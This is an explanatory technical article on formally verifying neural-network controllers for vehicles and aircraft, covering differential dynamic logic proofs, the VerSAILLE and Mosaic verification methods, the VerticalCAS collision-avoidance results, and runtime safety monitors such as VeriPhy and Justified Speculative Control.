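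The specification ψ can also require more accuracy over a smaller range. Suppose it requires a deviation below 0.5, but only for readings up to 2.5. The induction then keeps the car within 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.25 of the centre, so the readings stay within 2.5 and the proof still holds. A network that is accurate in the middle of the road but less accurate near the edges could satisfy this ψ and fail the original one. If a verifier finds a counterexample near the edge, it may be worth trying a different ψ before retraining the network.

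A controller can even be safe while violating ψ, and the 1990 program is an example. According to a worked version of the problem by Imandra, which makes a theorem prover of the same name, that program uses only whether the current and previous positions are positive, negative or zero. Positions in its setting are whole numbers and there is no sensor error, so the matching ψ has a tolerance of 2. The ideal command is +1 if the vehicle moves from 3 to 1 and −5 if it moves from 1 to 3. All these positions are positive, so the program must give the same command in both cases, but no number is within 2 of both +1 and −5.

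The program is safe because the vehicle never moves from position 1 to position 3. Imandra's proof lists 13 combinations of position and total sideways velocity (the vehicle's own plus the wind's) and shows that each always leads to another on the list. In every listed combination with the vehicle at position 1, it is already moving back at 2 or 3 units per step. The property ψ requires a good response even in situations that never arise under this controller. A counterexample to ψ is therefore a reason to investigate a network, but not proof that the system is unsafe.

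### Finding ψ

The composition rule gives no method for finding ψ. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) say in *Vehicle* that finding it usually takes deep expertise in the problem domain. For the car, the main step was noticing that the wind and the velocity matter only through their sum.

Daggitt and colleagues consider a drug-dosing device whose network reads five facts about a patient, including the current concentration of the antibiotic vancomycin in the blood, and chooses the next dose. Here Φ is the property that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. It is awkward to state as a property of the network because the concentration at any moment depends on every earlier dose, and each dose takes time to reach its peak.

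Their solution was to restrict the timing of the doses. If the device always waits at least as long as a dose takes to peak, then all the earlier doses are already wearing off when it gives a new one. Their combined concentration can only fall from that point. It is therefore enough for the network to satisfy

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

This property covers a single decision and leaves out the patient's history. In the exported example, the concentration limit is 30 and each unit of drug adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration, so at a concentration of 20 the network may give up to about 240 units. The exact peak involves logarithms and exponentials, but the condition given to the verifier is linear because it replaces the exponentials with slightly pessimistic constants. The proof now depends on the restriction on timing, so the guarantee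 fails if the device's software ever gives a dose early. The property also doesn't ensure that the treatment works, since a network that gives almost no drug satisfies it.

Researchers have tried to automate the search for ψ. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the system property and the conventional components, and computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe, so the assumption excludes no behaviour unnecessarily. The method uses this assumption to monitor the network while it runs, and to extract local specifications for training and testing. *Safe AI* (2022) proposes a similar backwards calculation through the controller, but only as an initial idea. Engineers can also obtain ψ from a control envelope, which describes all the actions that a hybrid-system proof has shown to be safe.

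Other methods start from examples of good behaviour or from general measures of quality. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) introduces SpecTRA, which groups the common behaviours of algorithms that experts already trust into a specification. Its specifications for networks that control video quality and internet congestion exposed previously unknown weaknesses in those networks. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tests another generator on four applications. Its specifications scored up to 53% higher than hand-written ones on F1, a standard measure that combines accuracy and coverage. A high score is evidence that a specification describes sensible behaviour, but it does not show that ψ implies Φ, so the system proof is still needed.

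### The model and the trained network

The rule does not test whether W matches reality, because its conclusion is also about W. The two can differ greatly, as the crosswind car shows. Suppose the sensor reads −3.25 and then 3.25, meaning that the car has crossed the whole road in one step. The ideal command is −9.75, so ψ requires the network to change the sideways velocity by at least 8.5. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial on the same example, measures position in metres and wind in metres per second. With one-second steps, the car would have to change its sideways speed by more than 30 km/h instantly. No real car can do this, but the proof succeeds because the model does not limit the command. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy and say that real dynamics are far more complicated.

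The rule also does not make ψ(N) true. Even training a network directly on ψ does not guarantee that it satisfies ψ, and Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that guaranteeing this was still an open problem. The crosswind task is also unusually easy. Daggitt and colleagues admitted in 2022 that it hardly challenges a network and needs far fewer than 20,000 nodes.

A practical controller would also have to reach waypoints and avoid obstacles. These goals would leave Φ unchanged but give the network more inputs, and they could conflict with staying on the road. The tolerance in ψ leaves some room for them because, for any pair of readings, the system proof holds whichever command the network outputs within a range 2.5 wide.

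## Deriving the network's obligation from a hybrid-system proof

Someone had to find the crosswind car's ψ by hand, by noticing which quantities cancel. But for many systems, control engineers have already proved which actions are safe in which states, often without any neural network in mind. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to turn such a proof into a network property. The proof's safety guarantee then holds for all future time with any network that satisfies the property.

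The VerSAILLE method starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic (dL). The logic consists of a small programming language for systems that mix software with continuous motion, and a set of rules for proving statements about programs in that language.

### A programming language with differential equations

Programs in dL are known as hybrid programs. Seven constructs are enough to write them:

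| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Sets x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | Sets x to any real number |
| `?Q` | Continues if Q is true and otherwise discards the run |
| `{x' = f(x) & Q}` | Lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
| `α; β` | Runs α and then β |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |

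Several of these allow more than one outcome, so one program can describe everything that a controller, a driver or the wind might do. More familiar constructs are combinations of the seven. For example, "if Q then α else β" becomes `(?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β)`.

The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, which is the form a safety claim takes. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run.

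Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate the language with a deliberately crude car. Its position p must stay above 0. The controller runs at least once every T seconds and sets the velocity v, which takes effect immediately. With t as a clock, the plant is

`t := 0; {p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}`

The differential equation may stop at any moment up to T, so a claim about every run of the system also covers the moments between controller executions.

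For the controller, the model contains a control envelope, which describes all the actions a controller may safely take without choosing among them:

`v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0)`

This program picks any velocity and discards the run if that velocity could bring the car to 0 or beyond within T seconds. If the car is at 10 m and T is half a second, any velocity above −20 m/s passes. The safety claim is then

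`T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(envelope; plant)*] p > 0`

### Proving the envelope safe

KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for dL. Its rules break a program down piece by piece until only statements about real numbers remain, which automatic procedures can decide.

The user supplies a loop invariant, here T > 0 and p > 0, and shows that one pass through the loop preserves it. The rule for `v := *` requires the claim to hold for every v, and the rule for the test lets the user assume p + Tv > 0. After t seconds the car is at p + vt. If v is zero or positive, the car never falls below its starting position. If v is negative, its lowest position is p + Tv, which the test ensures is positive. The car therefore stays above 0 however often the loop repeats.

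Few real systems have such simple equations, but dL can also prove claims about differential equations without solving them. One example is the braking car's invariant, v² ≤ 2bd. Under full braking, d' = −v and v' = −b, so the derivative of 2bd − v² is −2bv + 2bv = 0 and the inequality stays true. This argument uses only derivatives, so dL can establish invariants even for equations that have no closed-form solution, as *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, points out.

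The control period T is a symbol in the crude car's theorem, so one proof covers every value of T. Engineers who change T don't have to prove the envelope again, but they do have to recheck the network.

Envelopes should allow as much as they safely can. The envelope `v := *; ?(v ≥ 0)` is also safe, because the car never moves towards 0, but it rules out every controller that approaches an obstacle. The condition p + Tv > 0 rules out only velocities that could bring the car to 0 before the controller has to run again.

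### From the envelope to a controller monitor

A proof about the envelope is not yet a proof about any particular controller. ModelPlex, a technique based on the rules of dL, supplies part of the link by deriving a controller monitor from the envelope. The monitor is a formula about the values before and after the controller runs, with a plus sign marking the new ones. For the car, it has to satisfy

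`monitor → ⟨envelope⟩ v = v⁺`

In words, if the monitor is true, then some run of the envelope sets the velocity to v⁺. The envelope has such a run exactly when there is a v with p + Tv > 0 and v = v⁺, which simplifies to

p + Tv⁺ > 0.

The complete monitor also requires the controller to leave the position alone and reset the clock.

The next section describes how engineers can evaluate this formula while a controller is running and override any action that violates it. VerSAILLE uses the same formula before the controller runs.

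### The obligation and the mirror program

The network has to satisfy the monitor in every state that the system could reach, and the invariant contains all of those states. Its obligation is therefore that the invariant implies the monitor. For the crude car, this is

p > 0 ⇒ p + Tv⁺ > 0,

where v⁺ is the network's output for the input p. This is the ψ of the composition rule.

For positive p, the two-ReLU network that steered the cart in the section on reachability outputs −p, so p + Tv⁺ equals (1 − T)p, which is positive exactly when T is below 1. The network meets its obligation with the cart's control period of half a second, but not with a period of two seconds, since a car at 1 m would travel at −1 m/s and could reach −1 m before the next command. The braking car's ψ left out the sampling rate, but this one contains it because ModelPlex derived it from a model of the whole loop.

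The query for the network verifier combines the invariant with the negated monitor, which here means p > 0 and p + Tv⁺ ≤ 0.

To draw a conclusion about the real loop, dL also needs a program that represents the network. Teuber and colleagues call it a nondeterministic mirror. For a network g that controls the car, it is

`v⁺ := *; ?(v⁺ = g(p)); v := v⁺`

The program picks any number, discards the run unless the number is the network's output, and assigns it to the velocity. The test must be a formula in real arithmetic, which is possible because each ReLU y = max(0, z) can be written as "z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0". The formula would be enormous for a large network, but nobody has to work with it in KeYmaera X. It gives a precise meaning to the claim that the system is safe with this network in the loop.

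The soundness theorem combines these parts. Suppose someone has proved

`initial → [(envelope; plant)*] safe`

and a sound verifier has found no input for which the invariant holds and the monitor fails. It follows that

`initial → [(mirror; plant)*] safe`

The proof is by induction on the number of passes through the loop. The system starts inside the invariant. Whenever it is inside, the network's action satisfies the monitor, so the envelope could have taken the same action. The plant responds the same way to an action whatever produced it, so the envelope's proof guarantees that the next state is also inside the invariant. Since this argument does not depend on the network's internal structure, the theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions as well as ReLU.

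A network is usually trained on a limited range of inputs and may behave badly outside it. VerSAILLE therefore lets the user add range limits to the invariant and a matching test at the end of the plant. The test discards any run that leaves the range, so the guarantee does not cover those runs. Someone has to argue separately that the real system stays within the limits, for example because the car cannot physically go faster.

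The method also relies on people to find a good envelope and an invariant, which takes creativity. A narrow envelope produces a strong ψ that even safe networks may not satisfy.

### Why the queries are nonlinear

Once T has a value, the crude car's obligation is linear, and most network verifiers can check it. That changes as soon as the controller sets the acceleration instead of the velocity. Teuber and colleagues use the example of a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative while the cars are getting closer, and a the rate at which v changes. With B as the strongest braking, the invariant takes the same form as the braking car's:

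p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v².

The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to hold its speed if

2B(p + Tv) > v²,

so that braking would still be enough after another T seconds. If the car ahead is stationary, the following car drives at 20 m/s, B is 5 m/s² and T is a tenth of a second, this condition becomes p > 42. That is the braking distance calculated in the first section for one speed, and the formula gives the corresponding distance for every speed.

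For any other acceleration a, the same reasoning gives

2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)².

This condition checks the state at the end of the control period, but the gap may be smallest partway through, if the car stops closing in and begins to fall back. The smallest gap is then p − v²/2a, which must be positive. The envelope therefore also requires that the gap was already growing when the period began, that the cars are still getting closer when the period ends, or that v² < 2ap.

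The resulting query contains squares, products of inputs and outputs, and nested alternatives. For collision avoidance, the queries had up to 112 different comparisons, nested up to nine levels deep. Network verifiers in 2024 typically accepted only linear constraints in a fixed arrangement (see the section on query formats).

### Mosaic: partition, approximate, then check exactly

Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, to break such a query into linear ones. Their tool N³V (also written NCubeV) implements Mosaic for ReLU networks and passes the linear queries to nnenum, an existing network verifier.

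Mosaic first adds linear approximations of every nonlinear constraint to the formula. For example, when B = 100 and v is between 0 and 100, the constraint p ≥ v²/(2B) holds if v is at most 50 and p is at least 12.5, or if v is above 50 and p is at least 50. This approximation is pessimistic. At v = 60 and p = 30, it fails even though the exact constraint holds, since 60²/200 is 18. Mosaic therefore keeps the exact constraint in the formula alongside its approximations.

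The tool then divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions. Within each region, every linear constraint on the inputs is either true throughout or false throughout. The verifier receives a simple set of inputs and a list of forbidden outputs, a format it can handle. A more direct translation would create a separate query for each combination of input region and forbidden output, so the verifier would analyse the same inputs repeatedly.

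For each region, nnenum finds all the inputs that might lead to a forbidden output. Some are false alarms caused by the approximations. To remove them, the tool groups the suspicious inputs into smaller regions in which no ReLU changes state. The network is a linear function in each of these, so the tool can substitute that function into the original nonlinear formula and use Z3, a general constraint solver, to check whether a real violation exists. The number of unknowns depends only on the number of network inputs, not on the number of neurons.

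This last step makes Mosaic complete. In principle, it reports a network as unsafe exactly when a real violation exists within the chosen ranges, whereas reachability tools often return "unknown" because their approximations are too loose. Mosaic's running time can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

For one of the collision-avoidance networks, the logical structure of the query allowed up to 39 trillion combinations of constraints, which Mosaic reduced to 19,000 queries. Most of this reduction came from discarding impossible combinations early, such as those that require a number to be both above 2 and below 1. This left about 66,700 combinations, and grouping the forbidden outputs by input region reduced the number of queries by a further factor of 3.5. Mosaic needed about 78,500 calls to a constraint solver, whereas a method that first wrote out every combination might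 have had to check trillions.

General solvers failed to answer even the simpler cruise-control query when given the whole network as a formula. Z3 returned "unknown", and three others ran for 12 hours without returning an answer. N³V took 87 seconds to find violations in one network and 124 seconds to verify a retrained version.

### Cruise control and an airship

That cruise-control network, which had four layers of 64 ReLUs, produced unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and simulations from some of those states ended in a crash. Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting about 13% of the training runs in regions where N³V had found violations. After two rounds, N³V proved the network safe for trips of any length, except at gaps below 0.08 with almost no relative speed, where a simple emergency brake could take over.

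They also tried four reachability tools on 0.009% of the same states. Only NNV produced a guarantee, which covered 0.1 seconds and took 711 seconds to compute. The developers of N³V ran this 2024 comparison themselves, although they tried between 4 and 12 configurations of each tool. Reachability tools do well on other cruise-control problems, such as the competition benchmark that covers five seconds from a given set of starting states.

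A network that steered an airship through gusty wind flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space. Testing missed the fault because the simulated gusts were uniformly random and hardly ever produced the sequences that would have exposed it. The dL proof behind this check was adapted from an earlier one, so the approach can reuse existing results.

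### Networks that tell pilots to climb or descend

The main test was VerticalCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend and comes from the reachability competition. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes one network for each of the nine possible previous advisories. Each network takes the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time until their closest approach, and scores nine possible advisories. Each was trained on about four million points on a grid, but a proof must also cover all the states between those points.

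Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues, who had proved in dL which advisories are safe. They considered intruders in level flight, with altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and times to closest approach of 6 to 40 seconds. The analysis ran on a laptop processor.

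| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | First counterexample after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 58 min |
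| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 32 min |

Two of the eight networks passed. For "do not climb", the approximations alone produced false alarms, and only the exact check could give a definite answer. The number of regions is a poor measure of how dangerous a network is, because regions vary widely in size. The complete list of regions is more useful for retraining, or for deciding when a backup controller should take over.

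In one counterexample, the system has advised the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent at that rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. A rough calculation shows why a late reversal is dangerous. An aircraft climbing at exactly 1,500 feet per minute rises 25 feet per second. If it accelerates downwards at a third of g, the minimum that the model requires for this advisory, it takes 4.7 seconds to reach the same rate of descent, and by then it is back at its starting altitude. After six seconds it is only about 33 feet lower, whereas it would have gained 150 feet by continuing to climb. Aircraft must be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they pass to avoid a near mid-air collision. Other counterexamples involve no reversal. In one, the network repeats an advisory to descend at 2,500 feet per minute or more, and the aircraft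 still come too close.

The two safe results do not make the complete system safe, because each advisory determines which network runs next and an encounter can pass from a safe network to an unsafe one. The results also apply only to intruders in level flight. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks.

The study also left out "clear of conflict" advisories, as Jeannin and colleagues had done. A network could therefore give the pilot a false all-clear and still count as safe. Property 3 of ACAS Xu covers this kind of mistake, but for the system that gives turning advice.

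These networks, with 270 ReLUs each, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. They are small compared with many networks in the annual verification competition, but many competition queries concern small changes to one input, whereas N³V has to cover the full range of states. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe over an infinite horizon.

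The final limitation is that, as Daggitt and colleagues point out, people used pen and paper to combine KeYmaera X's proof about the envelope with N³V's result about the network. The soundness theorem justifies this step, but no program checked that both tools used the same formulas and variable meanings. If someone made an error when copying the monitor from one tool to the other, the conclusion could be false even though both results were correct.

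### Developments since 2024

In 2025, Prebet and colleagues applied the method to networks that drive a car on a highway. The next section covers that study because it also tested monitors. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues, including Teuber, joined network and system proofs inside general-purpose theorem provers, but for different examples.

General network verifiers are also beginning to accept nonlinear queries, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express. The 2026 verification competition included a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark with 50 queries about one network and an average time limit of about 100 seconds per query. According to Ladner and colleagues, the three highest-placed tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, all entered this benchmark. The collision-avoidance queries are far more complex, so success on cruise control would not show that a verifier can handle them.

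Researchers also continue to use dL for complete vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) models a waypoint-following vehicle as a controller and plant in a loop. It expresses both safety and liveness in dL, where liveness means that the vehicle eventually does what it should. A controller that never moves the vehicle could satisfy many safety properties, but it would fail the liveness property.

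The need for an expert to prove the envelope may be shrinking fastest. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes proof scripts for KeYmaera X. The prover runs each script and reports where it fails, and the model summarises the lessons before trying again. Because KeYmaera X checks every step, a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem.

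The evaluation used five difficult problems, including a train with air brakes and a coolant system for a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X's existing automation solved none of them. The language model solved two when it received the full history of its attempts, and all five when it worked from summaries. Each proof took at most eight runs and $24 of model calls. The coolant problem had taken a human expert three days.

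The same system also produced verified control envelopes, which VerSAILLE needs as input, for four of the five problems. None of the problems involved a neural network, and people still wrote the physics models. If a model contains the wrong differential equation, KeYmaera X will accept a correct proof about the wrong plant, and the network's obligation will be based on the same mistake.

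## Monitoring a controller that has not been proved safe

Six of the eight VerticalCAS networks failed verification, and many others are too large for anyone to try. A system can still use such a network if its software checks every action before carrying it out. The controller monitor from the last section can serve as this check, because it is only a formula about the current state and the proposed action. If the formula is false, the software substitutes an action that satisfies it.

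In the notation W(S(N)), monitoring moves the safety argument from N to S. The composition rule requires a proof of ψ(N) because S may pass the network's output straight to the plant. With a monitor, S carries out only actions that the control envelope allows, so Φ(W(S(f))) holds for every function f, even one that returns random numbers. The claim covers only the system, and the network itself may still output unsafe actions.

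In a Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller backs up a fast, unproved one. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend this architecture for vehicles and robots that use large vision and language models, because direct verification scales badly to models that large.

### VeriPhy: override the action with a fallback

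ModelPlex states its monitors in exact real arithmetic, which an onboard computer cannot execute without error, as the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out. VeriPhy turns the monitor into machine code and proves that the code preserves the safety theorem. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, demonstrate it on a small robot at distance d from an obstacle. The robot has top speed V, and its controller runs at least every ε seconds. The envelope always allows it to stop, and allows any speed up to V if d ≥ εV. The main part of the monitor is therefore

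(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

The generated program works as follows:

1. It reads the sensors and checks that the system starts in a state the proof covers.
2. It asks the unproved controller for an action.
3. It evaluates the controller monitor. If the result is true, it carries out the action. If the result is false, or too close to call after rounding, it carries out the fallback, which for the robot is to stop.
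4. It reads the sensors again and evaluates a plant monitor, which checks that the world behaved as the model assumes.
5. If the plant monitor is true, it returns to step 2. Otherwise it leaves the loop and reports a violation.

For the robot, the plant monitor requires the new distance to be at least v(ε − t), where t is the time since the last command, so that the robot still has room to continue at its current speed until the next deadline. An obstacle that moves towards the robot can violate this condition. VeriPhy then switches to recovery code written by the user, which may well stop the robot in time but has not been proved to do so.

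In tests, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. One controller was designed to jump to the top speed of 25 cm/s near the obstacle. VeriPhy overrode it about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away.

### Justified Speculative Control: choose among the allowed actions

A network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) often gives a probability for each possible action. Suppose it gives 60% to accelerating, 30% to holding speed and 10% to braking, and the monitor forbids only accelerating. VeriPhy discards the network's choice and brakes. Justified Speculative Control (JSC) removes the forbidden action and holds speed, the most probable action left.

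Fulton and Platzer designed JSC for use both during and after training (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, 2018). In each control period, JSC checks whether the last action changed the state in a way consistent with the model. If so, it restricts the network to the actions that the controller monitor allows. If not, it lets the network choose any action, because a model that no longer describes the world may rule out the wrong actions. The safety theorem does not cover this "speculative" case.

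Their experiment used simulated cruise control and a simple learning algorithm that stores its strategy in a table. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned strategies from 12,848 starting states.

| Outcome | With JSC | Without JSC |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 10,492 |
| Loses the car ahead by falling behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

JSC prevented every crash and produced more successful runs, but in 96% of cases the car fell behind. The monitor makes a strategy safe, but the strategy still has to learn the task. In another experiment, the simulator sometimes moved the cars closer together, which the model did not allow for. Between three and seven starting states then led to crashes with JSC, compared with more than 10,500 without it.

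### What the guarantee requires

Both designs need a safe action in every state the system can reach. For VeriPhy, someone must prove that the fallback satisfies the monitor everywhere inside the invariant. JSC needs at least one allowed action on the network's list. Stopping works as a fallback for a slow robot, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Prebet and colleagues cite the lack of an obvious fallback as one reason to verify a network in advance.

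The check must also run on time. The robot's control cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, mostly because of a slow sensor driver, so Bohrer and colleagues set ε to 220 milliseconds. At top speed the robot covers 5.5 cm in that time. The plant monitor detects a late cycle, but only after the robot has travelled the extra distance.

The sensors must report the true state within known bounds. The robot's distance sensor could be off by 3 cm. If it read 6 cm when the obstacle was 3 cm away, the monitor would allow full speed and the robot could hit the obstacle before the next check, so the software has to subtract the possible error from the reading first. JSC's theorem makes the stronger assumption that the controller observes the complete state directly.

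A shield's effectiveness also depends on sensor range. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built a different shield for a simulated car that can see 200 m ahead, and they note that the safe distance may be longer than that. For example, a car travelling at 40 m/s on the wet road from the first section needs 320 m to stop. Their shield stays inactive while no car is visible ahead, so in this case it would react too late to a stationary car.

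### A highway model with uncertain brakes and reaction time

Bombarda and colleagues worked on a challenge set for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods, in which a neural network drives a car on a simulated highway. Prebet and colleagues took up the same challenge and tried monitoring, shielding and advance verification on the same controller.

The dL model has two cars in a single lane. Neither car reverses or exceeds a speed limit, and the other car may brake or accelerate at any moment. The controlled car observes the road at irregular intervals of at most T seconds. Its braking power may vary during the trip, but it can always achieve a deceleration of at least b. The other car may decelerate at up to B.

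When the controlled car is behind, the worst case is that the car ahead brakes at B. The invariant requires that if the controlled car responded with its weakest braking, it would still stop behind the other car. For example, let both cars travel at 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and B = 10 m/s². The car ahead stops within 20 m and the controlled car within 40 m, so the gap between them must exceed 20 m. Any other action must leave enough room after a further T seconds. If T is one second and the car accelerates at 5 m/s², the thresholds are:

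| Action | Distance until the car can stop | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 40 m | more than 20 m |
| Hold speed | 20 + 40 = 60 m | more than 40 m |
| Accelerate | 22.5 + 62.5 = 85 m | more than 65 m |

With a gap of 50 m, the monitor forbids only accelerating, as in the earlier example.

KeYmaera X proved that the cars never collide, however long the trip, provided they start in a state where a crash is avoidable. A separate theorem covers the case where the controlled car is ahead and must avoid being hit from behind. Both proofs hold for any values of the limits. Prebet and colleagues then refined the model's controller to match a network that scores three actions (brake, hold speed and accelerate). They also simplified the monitor to a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. KeYmaera X checked both steps.

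### Two networks that passed simulation

The first network had two layers of 256 ReLUs. With it in control, the car never crashed in 1,000 simulated trips in ordinary traffic. NCubeV, the verifier from the last section, then took 3.6 hours to list all 14,917 regions of inputs where the network could choose an unsafe action. Simulations from points in those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the number rose to 3,593.

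Prebet and colleagues trained the second network under harsher conditions. They started 80% of the runs in states that satisfied the invariant, and in each control period a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. They also fixed the car's braking at 5 m/s² and shrank the network to two layers of 16 ReLUs to make it easier to verify. This network had no crashes in 1,000 trips with emergency stops.

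The second network also failed verification. In 1.9 hours, NCubeV found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. These counts do not show that the second network was worse than the first, because its specification covered up to four cars ahead instead of one. Both networks had perfect scores in simulation despite having thousands of unsafe regions.

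### The measured effect of monitoring and shielding

Prebet and colleagues tested the first network on its own, with a VeriPhy-style monitor, and with JSC. Every trip began in a state where a crash was avoidable. They presented the full results in June 2025. The reward is the score that training maximises.

| Traffic | Measure | Network alone | VeriPhy | JSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
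| Ordinary | Trips with a crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency stops, weakest brakes | Reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Emergency stops, weakest brakes | Trips with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

With the monitor, a controller that had crashed in 996 of 1,000 trips never crashed. In ordinary traffic, VeriPhy's overrides reduced the reward by about 5%, while JSC did not measurably reduce it. The car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps under JSC and in none under VeriPhy.

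These zeros were measured in a simulator, whereas the theorem applies to the dL model. Prebet and colleagues implemented the monitor in Python, without VeriPhy's verified compilation. They also had to weaken JSC. In early experiments the simulator often departed from the model, so the full check of the model would have switched the shield off in most states. They replaced the full check with one that tested whether the current state satisfied the invariant, then loosened that check too because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

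### The gap between the model and the simulator

The most serious mismatch was in what the actions meant. In the written specification, "brake" slows the car. The networks supplied with the challenge instead raised or lowered a target speed, which a separate low-level controller tried to reach. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s, so the car still speeds up.

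The monitor always allows braking when the car is behind, so with this configuration it could approve the action that causes a crash. Prebet and colleagues therefore changed the simulator's settings and trained new networks. Bombarda and colleagues used the supplied networks, and their shield replaces an unsafe choice with the action "slower". If they kept the supplied settings, that action may not slow the car either.

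The remaining mismatches distorted what the networks learned. The simulator moves the other cars with a formula devised to study congestion, so those cars rarely brake hard. It always gives the controlled car full braking power, although the specification guarantees only the minimum. It also appears to start trips from a small part of the permitted states. A network trained there gets little or no practice with sudden stops or weak brakes, and the proof requires it to handle both.

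The simulator also advances in small time steps, while the model's cars move continuously. The car crashed from some of the second network's counterexamples even when it braked immediately, 181 times in ordinary traffic and 40 times with emergency stops. These crashes seemed to contradict the theorem, but they disappeared with finer time steps, while nearly all the crashes caused by the network's own choices remained. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² stops after 40 m. A simulator that updates ten times a second, using the speed at the start of each step for the whole step, calculates 41 m. With a hundred updates a second, it calculates 40.1 m.

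A mismatch of this kind weakens the system claim even if the network satisfies its specification. The theorem is about one W and one S, and the simulations test another pair, so neither result supports the other. The error is not always in the simulator. Prebet and colleagues ask whether they should have built a different dL model instead of changing the actions. They could refer to a written specification, which many projects lack.

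### Monitoring compared with advance proof

Monitoring scales to large networks much better than proving them safe does. Evaluating the formula for one state takes the same amount of computation whether the network has 32 neurons or a billion, whereas NCubeV's running time can grow exponentially with network size. Engineers can also retrain or replace the network without redoing any proofs.

Monitoring reduces performance more when the monitor intervenes often or the fallback controller is crude. A 5% loss of reward is modest, but a narrow envelope could make a car brake constantly. A verified network never needs correcting, so it can run on a device with no monitor. Verification also finds faults before anyone is at risk.

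Monitoring also changes the trusted base, the tools and assumptions that must be correct for the proof to hold. It removes the network verifier and the network's code but adds the monitor, the fallback and the timing of each check. VeriPhy reduces what must be trusted in these additions by exporting KeYmaera X's proof to a separate checker, proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, and by using a verified compiler. Bohrer and colleagues still have to trust about 12,000 lines of theorem-prover code, a small parser, the procedures that decide arithmetic, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. They also assume that the unproved controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.

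Both approaches rely on the physical model, but a monitored system can detect some departures from it while running, which a proof completed before deployment cannot do. Later work has concentrated on making this kind of execution more robust and extending it to more models, including robots that follow waypoints, according to Worcester Polytechnic Institute's project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*.

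## Controllers that act on camera images

The controllers discussed so far receive a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed. Many vehicles and aircraft rely on a camera instead, and a neural network has to estimate those quantities from the pixels. This makes the composition rule harder to apply, because the network property ψ has to describe a set of inputs, and nobody has a formula for the set of images that a given physical state can produce.

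### Properties over pixels

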